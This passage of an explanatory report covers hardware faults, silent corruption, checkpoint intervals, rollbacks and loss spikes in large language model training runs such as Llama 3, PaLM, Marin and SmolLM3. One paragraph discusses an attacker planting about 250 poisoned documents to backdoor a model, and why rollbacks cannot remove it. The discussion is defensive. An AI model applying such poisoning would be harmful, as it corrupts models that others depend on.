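| How often the fault visibly affects the loss | Steps until it is likely to appear | Cost of repeating lost training | Cost of diagnosis |
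|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1 step in 10 | 10 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1 step in 100 | 100 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.51% | 29% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.51% | 290% |

Diagnosing a fault takes more computing than retraining, however often the fault appears, and the gap widens as faults become rarer. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps, finding the GPU responsible would take almost as much computing as training three complete models.

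The percentages in the table depend heavily on the run. The K2 Team's first training stage had 450,000 steps, so 10,000 steps would be about 2% of it. The percentages must therefore be based on a much shorter run, many repeated replays or long periods with idle GPUs. The table's trend with fault frequency is more reliable, since a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many steps to reappear.

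Engineers who run only the number of steps in the table may also miss the fault. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 steps. For a 95% chance, they would need to run about 3,000 steps.

SDCHunter also tends to miss rare faults. Replaying 100 steps has a 63% chance of exposing a fault that affects one step in 100, but only about a 10% chance of exposing one that affects one step in 1,000. This method would almost never catch a GPU that fails once in 100 million replays. The recovery time of under an hour probably applies to faults that recur more often, and to anomalies where the same data reliably triggers the error.

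### Removing machines before the cause is known

A training job can't continue while engineers search for a single bad GPU among 10,000, so it may be faster to remove some healthy machines along with the faulty one. ByteRobust, the system in Wan and colleagues' paper, uses this approach.

When a job hangs, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions the process is running. Most healthy machines show the same list. ByteRobust takes the machines whose lists differ from the rest, finds the group they have in common and removes the whole group. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, such a group typically had eight machines, of which only one or two were faulty. Removing all eight took out less than 1% of the job's 1,200 machines.

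In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines after a job hung during an evaluation, and training restarted on replacements. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

Stack traces are of little use against silent corruption, because a GPU that multiplies wrongly usually runs the same functions as a healthy one. ByteRobust therefore uses other evidence when the loss or gradient norm rises fivefold or a NaN appears. For a NaN, it stops training and tests the GPUs and the network. If these tests find no fault, each machine runs one step of a small reference model on fixed input, and ByteRobust compares the results bit for bit. If the comparison also finds no fault, ByteRobust restarts the job unchanged, and if the problem returns, it undoes recent code changes.

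The last resort is a group test. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is defective. ByteRobust first replays the job in six groups of consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six. The group with remainder 1, which contains machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups.

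The method needs only two rounds, but the fault has to appear in both. If the fault has a 30% chance of appearing in each round, it has a 9% chance of appearing in both. The replay also uses a version of the model with fewer layers. Zheng and colleagues avoided using a smaller model in SDCHunter because many faults appear only with the original sequence of operations and range of numbers.

ByteRobust needed the group test for only 1.2% of failures across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each. Removing machines after routine checks resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting the job unchanged resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. Wan and colleagues conclude that simple measures are enough for most incidents.

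The reported figures show that training resumed, but not that the cause was gone. An intermittent GPU defect may not reappear after a restart, in which case the GPU stays in the job. Undoing a code change can mislead engineers in the same way. ByteRobust attributes the fault to the code if training then runs normally, but a defective GPU might have stopped causing errors at the same time.

Numerical problems took much longer to resolve than errors that the GPU software reported. A NaN took 71 minutes on average and up to two hours, compared with about a minute and a half for a reported error.

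Diagnostic tests can create new anomalies for engineers to explain. In one job, training slowed down after NVIDIA's diagnostic tool removed a setting that kept the GPUs at a fixed speed.

### One bug with many symptoms

While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, which it called its largest chat model so far (*Introducing GPT‑4.5*, 2025), a single software bug caused several failures that seemed unrelated. Members of the team described this in a recorded discussion after the model's release.

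The engineers had built systems to tell hardware faults from software faults, but these did not settle the question. They had several competing explanations and voted on which was most likely. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording, the true cause "got the least votes". It was in torch.sum, PyTorch's function for adding numbers.

In one case at OpenAI, an engineer found a bug in PyTorch's function for adding numbers by reading through the code and asking which rarely used paths the training run would take. The bug had seemed unlikely because addition is so basic and so many people use PyTorch, but it was in a part of the function that most programs never reach. OpenAI mostly used its own code for heavy calculations and fell back on PyTorch in a few special cases, which happened to lead to the faulty part. When the team corrected the bug, all the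 open problems disappeared, even though their symptoms had seemed different.

The bug caused wrong results as well as crashes. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes silent correctness failures that took a long time to trace. An unsigned summary, *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, says that certain data made the function access the wrong part of memory. If that is right, it would explain both symptoms, because a program that reads from the wrong place may crash or continue with whatever value is stored there.

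Such a bug can look like a hardware fault even in an exact replay, because two healthy GPUs may have different values left over in the same part of memory. At ByteDance, a program that wrote to the wrong place in memory triggered AEGIS's alarm for faulty chips. Mismatches that move from one GPU to another suggest a software cause, because a hardware defect stays with the same chip.

Training continued while OpenAI's engineers looked for the cause. The crashes came only once every hundred or thousand steps, so they would have been easy to dismiss. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* describes the bug as rare but consistent across the training run. According to Deciphr AI, the team almost always starts a large run with unresolved problems and tries to make progress despite them.

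## What does a stop cost, and how far back must a run go?

OpenAI kept training while its engineers hunted for the bug, which makes more sense the more expensive a stop would be. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, divides the time lost to a crash into three parts: noticing the failure, preparing a replacement and repeating the lost steps. A suspected corruption adds a fourth, finding the cause. The total is

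$$T_{\text{lost}} = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{diagnose}} + T_{\text{restart}} + L\,t_{\text{step}},$$

where $L$ is the number of discarded steps and $t_{\text{step}}$ the time each one takes. If all chips wait, one lost hour on 16,384 GPUs is as much computing as a single GPU does in almost two years.

Chips sit idle after a crash until the run restarts, but they keep working after a silent error. The time before anyone notices the error therefore adds to the last term, because the team later throws away the steps run in that time.

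### From Llama 3 to 100,000 GPUs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its 405-billion-parameter model, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Of the unexpected stops, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and silent data corruption six. Software handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

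The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. So it lost less than 130 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per stop, even if the lost time includes all checkpoint saving.

Later runs did better at similar sizes. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% at ByteDance. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 95% to 97% for a recurring job at Meta but expect far less at three times that size.

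| Run | GPUs | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, full restart after each failure (calculated) | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, 2026, restart of one part only (calculated) | about 100,000 | 80% |

These percentages count a silently corrupted step as useful time, unless the team later discards it.

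Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at this size and a restart of about 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Much of the restart time goes to work that grows with the cluster. Connecting the GPUs to each other took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Returning all machines to the pool and requesting new ones can take five minutes, though keeping a few spare machines on standby avoids most of this delay. The first step after a restart takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load data.

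Restart time depends as much on software as on the number of GPUs. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting just 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. Restarting only part of a job also saves time. *MoFa* (2025) gives average recovery times of 307 seconds for a whole job, 262 for a pod (a container with part of the job) and 141 for a single process. At ByteDance, resubmitting a job on 16,384 GPUs after a code change took 768 seconds, while changing the code in place took 65.

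Salpekar and colleagues' own method divides the GPUs into 12 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. When one fails, the other 11 carry on. The repaired replica copies the latest state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress. It then receives the same total gradient as the others and applies the same update, so it has caught up. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, losing and restoring a replica stopped the whole run for about three minutes. If a full repair takes ten minutes, the run spends the other seven at eleven twelfths of its normal speed, and the useful share is

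$$\frac{8 + 7\times\tfrac{11}{12}}{18} = 80\% .$$

The size of this gain depends on the failure rate. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate would interrupt a 98,000-GPU job about every 51 minutes. Ten-minute restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training even without the new method. However, the 44% figure excludes the steps that a full restart would have to repeat.

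Copying the state of a healthy replica does not undo a corrupted update, because all replicas have applied it.

### Diagnosis

For failures with a clear error message, Wan and colleagues needed about a minute to notice the problem and 2 to 15 minutes to find the machine. One hang without a clear message took more than an hour and a half. Finding a GPU with silent corruption took more than eight hours of stress tests.

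Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

The GPU time lost to a stop depends mostly on whether the whole cluster sits idle during testing. Eight hours of testing with 16,384 GPUs idle would use about 131,000 GPU-hours. If the team first replaces the eight suspect machines, which have 64 GPUs in total, and resumes training, the same tests would use 512 GPU-hours.

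In reinforcement learning, a restart can also destroy answers the model has generated but not yet learned from. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) measured the time taken by restarts on 128 GPUs, with an artificial fault every ten steps. Restarting everything took about 20% of the total time. Restarting only the trainer, while the generator kept its answers, took less than 5%. Real faults are much rarer, so the difference in an ordinary run would be smaller.

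### How often to save if every failure is a crash

Frequent checkpoints cost time, but they reduce the number of steps a crash destroys. Let $C$ be the time that training waits for a save, $T$ the interval between saves and $\mu$ the mean time between crashes. Saving takes up a share $C/T$ of the run. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval, whatever the distribution of failures, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) points out, so it destroys $T/2$ of work. The share of time lost is roughly

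$$W(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2\mu}.$$

Restart time is missing because it costs the same for every crash and hardly affects the best interval. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{C}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2\mu} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{2C\mu}.$$

This is the Young–Daly rule, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined. At the best interval, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work take equal time, and together they take up a fraction $\sqrt{2C/\mu}$ of the run.

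Llama 3's rate was one crash every 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval is

$$\sqrt{2\times 1\times 186} \approx 19 \text{ minutes},$$

with a loss of 10.4%. Llama 3 lost less than 10% including restarts, so its saves probably held up training for less than a minute.

The exact interval between saves matters little. Doubling or halving it raises the share of time lost from 10.4% to 13%, and at 30 minutes, which *FFTrainer* calls typical, the share would be 11.4%. Larger clusters lose more time because $\mu$ is smaller. With a crash every 18 minutes and saves that take one minute, a team should save every 6 minutes and would still lose about a third of its time, before counting restarts. In an example from Benoit's lecture slides, where saves take 20 minutes, ten times as many failures raise the share from 17% to 53%.

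The solution is to make $C$ small. $C$ includes only the time that training waits, so software can reduce it by copying the state quickly and writing the copy to storage in the background. ByteDance's system copies each step's state into the memory of other machines and slows training by less than 1%. A crash then destroys very little work, but these copies cover only the latest steps, so the team still needs older checkpoints on disk in case an error went unnoticed.

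### Silent errors and the missing factor of 2

*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, notes that the Young–Daly formula originally dealt with failures that stop a program. A silent error does not stop the program, so a team that saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes may be saving wrong numbers each time.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses a run that verifies its state before saving a checkpoint. In the simplest version, the run trains for time $T$, verifies its state in time $V$ and, if it finds no error, saves a checkpoint in time $C$. If it finds an error, it returns to the previous checkpoint, which passed its own verification.

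Each interval now costs $V+C$. An error anywhere in the interval comes to light only at the end, so the run loses the whole interval:

$$W(T) = \frac{V+C}{T} + \frac{T}{\mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{(V+C)\mu}, \qquad W = 2\sqrt{\frac{V+C}{\mu}} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean time between silent errors. The crash formula has a 2 under the root because a crash loses half an interval on average. When the error loses a full interval, the second term no longer contains the half, so the 2 drops out. If the overheads and the failure rate were the same in both cases, the best interval for silent errors would be about 30% shorter.

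Llama 3's six known cases in 54 days make one every nine days, or 12,960 minutes. With ten minutes for verification and one for saving,

$$T = \sqrt{(10+1)\times 12{,}960} \approx 378 \text{ minutes} = 6.3 \text{ hours},$$

and the loss is 5.8%. If undetected cases made silent errors four times as common, the best interval would halve to 3.1 hours and the loss would double to 11.7%.

An extra test between two saves reveals errors sooner. With $k$ evenly spaced tests per checkpoint, an error costs on average

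$$\frac{k+1}{2k}$$

of the interval. That is all of it with one test, three quarters with two, and close to half with many, which brings back the factor of 2. Whether it pays depends on the price of a test. If testing took one minute and saving ten, three tests per checkpoint would reduce the loss from 5.8% to 5.2%. With ten-minute tests and one-minute saves, adding a second test would raise it to 7.0%.

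When saving a checkpoint takes less time than testing one, as in the Llama 3 example, a team can instead save many times between tests. Saving a crash checkpoint every 19 minutes gives about 20 checkpoints in the 6.3 hours between tests. If the test at the end fails, the team looks for the last clean checkpoint. Going back one at a time could take 20 tests, or more than three hours. Aupy and colleagues suggest testing the middle checkpoint first and then halving the remaining range each time, which takes about five tests. The run then has to repeat only about half the interval on average.

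These formulas all assume a test that catches every error, but no ten-minute test of a language model does. Evaluations and loss readings miss some kinds of damage, and replaying 6.3 hours of training takes another 6.3 hours on the same number of GPUs. The 5.8% is therefore the overhead with an ideal test, and a real team would have a higher overhead or miss some errors.

### When the latest checkpoints are contaminated too

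Many teams save checkpoints without fully testing them and learn of a problem later, from an odd reading. Every checkpoint saved since the error then contains its effects. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), a paper on scientific computing, warns that it is often impossible to tell which checkpoint is valid, or whether any is.

Even a short delay in discovering a fault can make the latest checkpoint unusable. Zheng and colleagues measured an average delay of 127 steps for the loss, and the K2 Team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. With those two figures, a save would fall between the fault and its discovery about half of the time, and returning to the latest checkpoint would then restore corrupted parameters.

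Aupy and colleagues prove that the best interval between saves stays the same when errors take longer to surface, correcting an earlier formula. Late discovery adds a fixed amount of lost time to each error, just as a longer restart would, however often the team saves.

The delay in detecting an error matters once storage runs short and the team keeps only its latest checkpoints. If all of them were saved after the error, the run has to restart from the beginning. Aupy and colleagues calculated this risk for a ten-day job that keeps three checkpoints. The machine has an error every 8.8 hours, and detecting one takes 17.5 minutes on average.

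| | Saving takes 10 minutes | Saving takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Interval with the least lost time | about 100 minutes | under 35 minutes |
| Time lost | 23.5% | 9.6% |
| Risk of having no clean checkpoint | 1 in 2,617 | 1 in 2 |
| Interval that lowers this risk to 1 in 10,000 | 133 minutes | 111 minutes |
| Time lost at that interval | 24% | 15% |

Faster saving makes the job more fragile because the team then saves more often, so its three checkpoints don't go back as far. To avoid this, the team can save less often, as in the last two rows, or keep more checkpoints.

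A team can also delete some of its older checkpoints, as the K2 Team did by usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. A checkpoint of their largest model takes up about 4.5 terabytes if the parameters and both running averages use four bytes per number. Keeping all 1,800 from the first training stage would have required about 8 petabytes, while keeping 90 requires about 0.4. Once the checkpoints in between are gone, a rollback may discard up to 5,000 steps more than necessary, or 1.1% of that stage. Aupy and colleagues mention keeping some older checkpoints as a topic for further research, so their risk figures apply only to keeping the most recent checkpoints without gaps.

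Meta warns that the effects of subtly wrong gradients can take weeks or months to appear. Rolling back a run on 16,384 GPUs by three weeks would discard 8.3 million GPU-hours, about a thousand times as much as a half-hour rollback.

### Repeat the same data or skip it?

After a rollback, the run has to resume from some position in the training data. Salpekar and colleagues follow a rule set by Meta's machine-learning experts to train on each batch exactly once. Repeating the batches whose updates were discarded obeys this rule, because the restored parameters don't include those updates.

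The data position has to match the restored parameters. If a run restores its parameters from step 1,000 but continues with the data for step 1,080, it skips 80 batches, or 2.7 billion tokens at the K2 Team's batch size. The loss would probably still look normal.

If a chip caused the anomaly, the run does not need to skip the data. Repeating the steps on healthy chips gives exactly the parameters the run would have had without the fault, provided training is deterministic. ByteDance's engineers also repeat a few steps after changing the code, to check that the new version reproduces the old loss curve bit for bit.

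Skipping batches makes sense when they were computed correctly but still set off a loss spike, because a deterministic replay would reproduce the spike. Wan and colleagues list skipping problematic batches among the usual remedies for loss spikes, and Google did it when training PaLM. Skipping 500 of the K2 Team's batches would lose only 0.1% of the first stage's tokens. The bigger drawback is that if the spike doesn't return after a skip, the team can't tell whether it came from the data or from a chip that happened to work correctly the second time. If a team has the resources, it learns more by repeating the data first and skipping only if the spike comes back.

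Reinforcement learning complicates the choice because the model writes its own training data. A team can save time after an ordinary crash by reusing the saved answers, but after a corrupted update, some of those answers come from the corrupted model. Training the restored model on them could bring back part of the damage, so a team should discard every answer generated since the error and let the restored model write new ones.

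### When the cause is still there

A rollback restores earlier parameters but doesn't fix a defective chip, which will go on to corrupt them again. Meta traced its 37 numerical interruptions to only seven servers. Removing each server after its first interruption would have avoided up to 30 of them, though engineers first had to identify the server responsible. Wan and colleagues also warn that when a job restarts, the scheduler may assign it other degraded machines, which can make things worse.

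If the cause is a software bug, the team has to fix the code first and then decide how far back to go. If the bug was there from the first step, every checkpoint contains its effects, and only a new run would remove them completely. The same is true of a mistaken reward, but its effects may also have spread into other datasets, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

A short rollback does little against poisoned text scattered through training. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 documents at random among the 450,000 steps of the K2 Team's first stage, and the team finds out at the end. Going back 5,000 steps removes the influence of about three documents, and repeating the same data puts it back. To remove the influence of all 250, the team would need to filter the text and return to a point before the first document, which on average comes at around step 1,800, so it would effectively be starting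 over.

Fewer documents might be harmless, since 100 did not reliably plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The model would have seen about 100 of the 250 by step 180,000, so the team could return to that point and train on filtered text from there. The team would still have to repeat 60% of the stage and recognise the remaining 150 documents among trillions of tokens, and nobody has tested whether this approach would work on a model of that size.

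## What have teams done after the first anomaly?

The loss of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, spiked roughly 20 times during training. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes, reports that Chowdhery and colleagues returned each time to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that seemed to have caused it. If the engineers noticed each spike at once, they lost only about 2,000 steps across the 20 rollbacks.

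Google's team tested whether the spikes came from bad text, which would justify skipping it. They trained on the batches around a spike again, but from a different checkpoint, and the loss did not spike. The text therefore caused a spike only in combination with the parameters and optimizer state that the run had reached at that point. The test does not rule out a one-off hardware error for any particular spike, because such an error would also have failed to return.

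Meta also changed the settings. *OPT* (2022) describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 GPUs over two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, so the run stopped almost twice a day. At each manual restart, engineers paused training and ran diagnostic tests to find bad machines. By the end they had removed more than 100 machines.

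When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and the run recovered. Because they made both changes together, they can't easily tell which one helped. The lower learning rate also had a lasting drawback, since it made later updates smaller. Early in training, the team also lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. They published the resulting learning-rate curve as an "empirical" schedule because it shows how they responded to trouble.

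Before training the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model, its developers tried to train one with 104 billion parameters. After each restart, it made a little progress and then diverged again. For the larger model, they switched from float16 to bfloat16, used cleaner text and added a normalisation layer, and that run had only one spike. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* attributes the earlier failure mainly to float16, which cannot store numbers above 65,504, and to poor-quality text. This is an educated guess, because the developers made all three changes at once.

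### The same text, with and without a spike

The K2 Team's smaller models support Google's finding about PaLM. They include two pairs of models that trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the number of spikes within each pair differed widely. The counts in *K2-Horizon* cover the path that led to each final model:

| Pair | Parameters | Peak learning rate | Spikes | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
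| A | 3.7 billion | 0.0004 | 225 | 1 |
| A | 36 billion | 0.0004 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 7 billion | 0.0003 | 403 | 43 |
| B | 32 billion | 0.00015 | 100 | 13 |

The models in pair A even had the same learning rate, so the difference must come from the models themselves. The smallest of the four had 225 spikes but only one rollback, which suggests the number of spikes is a poor predictor of whether a run needs intervention.

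The team examined one spike more closely in its 375-billion-parameter model. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training restarted ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked there or within the next four steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training passed the same stretch without a spike. So did four later attempts that started from the new checkpoint at step 199,500.

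Both paths probably used the same text, but the model's state differed. A defective chip would be unlikely to fail five times at almost the same step, so the problem was most likely already present in the old checkpoint, 38 steps before it showed in the loss. The replays were not exact, since the spikes began at slightly different steps. Small rounding differences that accumulated over 3,500 steps may have been enough for the model to avoid the problem.

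The spikes soon came back near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near step 200,520. The team then rolled back to step 200,000, which ended the long series of restarts. They had needed to go back 3,500 steps the first time and only 500 this time, and they could not have determined either distance from the loss curve.

The K2 Team rolled this model back 40 times during its first training stage, 35 of them after a spike. The deepest rollback was 4,217 steps, or 0.9% of the stage. The 7-billion-parameter model was once rolled back 22,124 steps, or 2% of its longer run.

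Chen and colleagues reached a similar view from their small models, where skipping the triggering batches only delayed the spikes. They hypothesize that the parameters and optimizer state are already unstable, and that filtering the text does not fix this instability.

K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the same open-source family as the K2 Team's models, also spiked again after a rollback. According to LLM360 (2024), the project behind it, the first major spike came after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team went back to checkpoint 160 and training returned to normal, but a second major spike began at checkpoint 186, while they were still repeating part of the abandoned run.

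Liu and colleagues write that they deliberately let training continue for "a few steps" after each spike so that others could study it. But 34 checkpoints are about 9% of the 360 they saved, so the team may have had other reasons for the delay too. They published the checkpoints from the spiked paths alongside the normal ones, so researchers can compare a damaged model with an undamaged one at the same point in training.

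### Marin: carry on, then change the model

Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments while they are running, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The model's loss spiked far more often than that of the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Machine failures were a lesser concern. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes recovery from interruptions as nearly automatic.

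When the Marin team posted the loss curve, some people said the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team carried on because, according to a 2025 account from Marin, the loss recovered quickly after each spike and the model was well ahead of the project's other models for the same amount of computing. The team admitted that the comparison with other models was loose, because the training text was different and the batches were much larger.

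Meanwhile, they tried to suppress the spikes:

- After about 56,400 steps, they lowered the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2. The gradient norm was usually about 0.2, so the old threshold had let through gradients up to five times the normal size.
- After about 72,200 steps, they began to shorten any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above its recent average. Unusually large updates had always preceded the spikes.
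- They also skipped steps by a similar rule, which they borrowed from OLMo. With normally distributed readings, a limit of two standard deviations would catch about one healthy step in 44.

The spikes became milder but did not stop. The team called one around step 80,000 the "Bad Spike". The loss jumped only slightly, but then settled at a higher level than before. The team had accidentally switched off the limit on updates in the preceding few thousand steps, which may have made the problem worse.

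The team tried several repairs from the checkpoint at step 80,000. Skipping the step that had set off the spike did not help. Next they rebuilt the optimizer state with data from the last good checkpoint, which kept training stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. They also replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer. That run spiked a little later, and its loss eventually began to climb.

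Finally, they added to the model the normalisation of queries and keys that OLMo 2 also uses, which keeps attention logits from growing too large. They kept the existing weights and optimizer state and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss was higher at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps. (The team's earlier account gives 6.5 billion tokens.) The spikes did not return during the next 80,000 steps.

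The instability was probably in the attention layers, because adding normalisation there fixed it, while rebuilding the optimizer state and switching optimizers did not. The team had known about this normalisation from the start but had left it out because their 8-billion-parameter model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly without it.

Starting over would have meant repeating 2.7 trillion tokens, about 42% of the final model's training. The team explained its choice with the motto "No flop left behind", a flop being a single arithmetic operation. They reasoned that, at worst, the altered run would diverge and they would discard it. Trying it risked little compute because a few hundred steps were enough to see whether it had worked.

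### Marin's largest rollback

Marin's largest rollback came later and had little to do with instability. For the last 32,000 steps, the team changed the mix of training text and gradually lowered the learning rate. The resulting model did well on most tests, but it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The cause was test questions in the training text. The team had updated its software to exclude the file containing them, but an old copy was still on the cluster. Seeing the questions in advance should have raised the score, but the copies lacked the calculation tags in the standard version of the test, and the model had learned to expect the text without them. The updates on those questions were corrupted in the sense that the team had not intended to train on them, and the loss did not show this.

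The training loss did reveal a second problem. Near step 190,000, it moved to a new level and stayed there, much as it had after the Bad Spike. This time the loss on held-out text did not change, so the team concluded that the training text had shifted and the model was fine. They traced the shift to the formula that shuffled the text. It chose the document at position $x$ in the new order as

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N,$$

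where $N$ is the number of documents, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. With 1,000 documents, $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, the order is 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 999, then 2, 5, 8. The formula uses every document once, but it sweeps through the collection from beginning to end three times. If similar documents are stored together, the model sees long stretches of similar text.

The team went back to step 160,000, replaced the shuffle and the maths text, and repeated all 32,000 steps. They discarded 1.07 trillion tokens of training, equal to a sixth of the final model's total. The GSM8K score rose from 55% to 69%, and the average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2.

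### SmolLM3: starting over with a normal loss curve

Test scores were also the only warning sign in a run described in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The team was training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs and planned to use 11 trillion tokens. After two days and about one trillion tokens, the logs looked normal and the loss was falling. But SmolLM3 scored lower than a saved checkpoint of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion parameters, from the same point in training.

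The SmolLM3 team had tested almost every change between the two models in advance. The main exception was tensor parallelism, which they needed because SmolLM3 did not fit on one GPU. To check it, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's settings, once with each layer split across two GPUs and once without. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores.

The bug was that both GPUs used the same random seed to set the starting weights, so the two slices of a layer did not start with independent random numbers. If two parts of a layer start with the same weights, they compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so the layer behaves like a layer half as wide. This may be why the model performed like a model little more than half its size.

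The bug had affected the run from its first step, so the team had no clean checkpoint to return to. They found and fixed it within a day of noticing the low scores, then started over. They said they restarted because they would otherwise have ended up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. The restart discarded training on about 9% of the planned tokens, or about 18,000 GPU-hours of work.

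Hugging Face advises teams to consider how serious a problem is and what caused it before deciding whether to restart, since they can correct many faults during the run.

### Runs reported to have no spikes

Some developers report that they never faced the decision. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks while pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. For Kimi K2, a 2025 model unrelated to the K2 Team's, Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. It credited a version of Muon that shrinks the query and key weights whenever attention logits grow too large. Marin's fix acted on the same part of the model, which strengthens the case that unstable attention causes many of the spikes in large runs. Muon alone is less likely to explain Kimi K2's stability because it did not fix Marin's run, although Marin's team says it had not tuned the optimizer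 properly.

Teams define spikes differently. DeepSeek's wording does not rule out spikes from which the run recovered. The K2 Team counts every jump of more than five standard deviations, and by that measure its 32-billion-parameter model had 100 spikes in a run the team calls stable.

A team's spike count also depends on whether it includes the branches it abandoned. In the first 210,000 steps of training its largest model, the K2 Team counted 83 spikes on the path to the final model and another 184 on discarded branches. A loss curve of the final path alone would have left out 69% of them.

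### Why teams carried on

The records give several reasons for continuing after an anomaly. Others are only plausible guesses from what the teams did:

| Reason for continuing | Example | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier spikes had recovered | Marin | Stated |
| The model was ahead of comparable ones | Marin | Stated |
| Restarting after a brief spike wastes time | *K2-V2* | Stated |
| Starting over would waste finished training | Marin | Stated |
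| Researchers could study the spiked model | Liu and colleagues | Stated |
| Nobody knew the cause | GPT-4.5 | Inferred |
| A restart might not help | BLOOM's 104-billion-parameter test | Inferred |
| The time on the machines was limited | SmolLM3 | Stated for a quick repair, inferred for continuing |

Earlier recoveries are a reasonable but weak argument that a run will recover again. Marin's loss recovered from spikes for tens of thousands of steps, then stopped recovering. *BioMatrix* tested checkpoints from both sides of a spike, which requires few resources and lets a team measure recovery instead of assuming it.

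*K2-V2* gives the clearest reasons both for continuing a run and for rolling it back. The team let narrow spikes pass to avoid a restart, but rolled the run back after wide ones because these sometimes lowered test results. Engineers can apply this rule without knowing what caused a spike, because it depends on the spike's width.

Teams often have to decide whether to continue without knowing what caused the anomaly. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) described the causes of loss spikes as still under intense discussion, and listed abnormal gradients in the embedding layer, long texts, attention and the Adam optimizer as possible causes. None of the teams in the table said they continued because they didn't know the cause. But a team that doesn't know the cause has nothing to repair if it stops, as when OpenAI kept training GPT-4.5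 while its engineers looked for the torch.sum bug.

Knowing the cause of an anomaly can be a better reason to continue. *COPUS* reports spikes whenever the batch size increased, and attributes them to the learning rate rising at once while AdamW's average of squared gradients took a few steps to catch up. All the spikes passed without intervention.

There is little evidence on how schedules affect a team's response. Before the main run, Hugging Face's team noticed that a new data loader made SmolLM3's loss noisier, and found that the loader could fill a whole batch with one long file. Because their reserved cluster time had already started, they spent about an hour reshuffling the stored text instead of rewriting the loader. Schedule pressure probably also discourages teams from stopping a run, but no team in these accounts reports this.

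### Failed runs seldom appear in print

These accounts come from teams that chose to publish, and most of their models turned out well. Hugging Face warns that published reports show only what worked, with some "rosy retrospection". Liu and colleagues add that developers often keep the details of large runs secret for business reasons. A team that continues past an anomaly and gets a good model can report that decision as part of its success, but a team that gets a bad model may never publish a report. The 104-billion-parameter attempts before BLOOM are known because the project kept a public record. Overall, continuing has probably failed more often than the published cases suggest.

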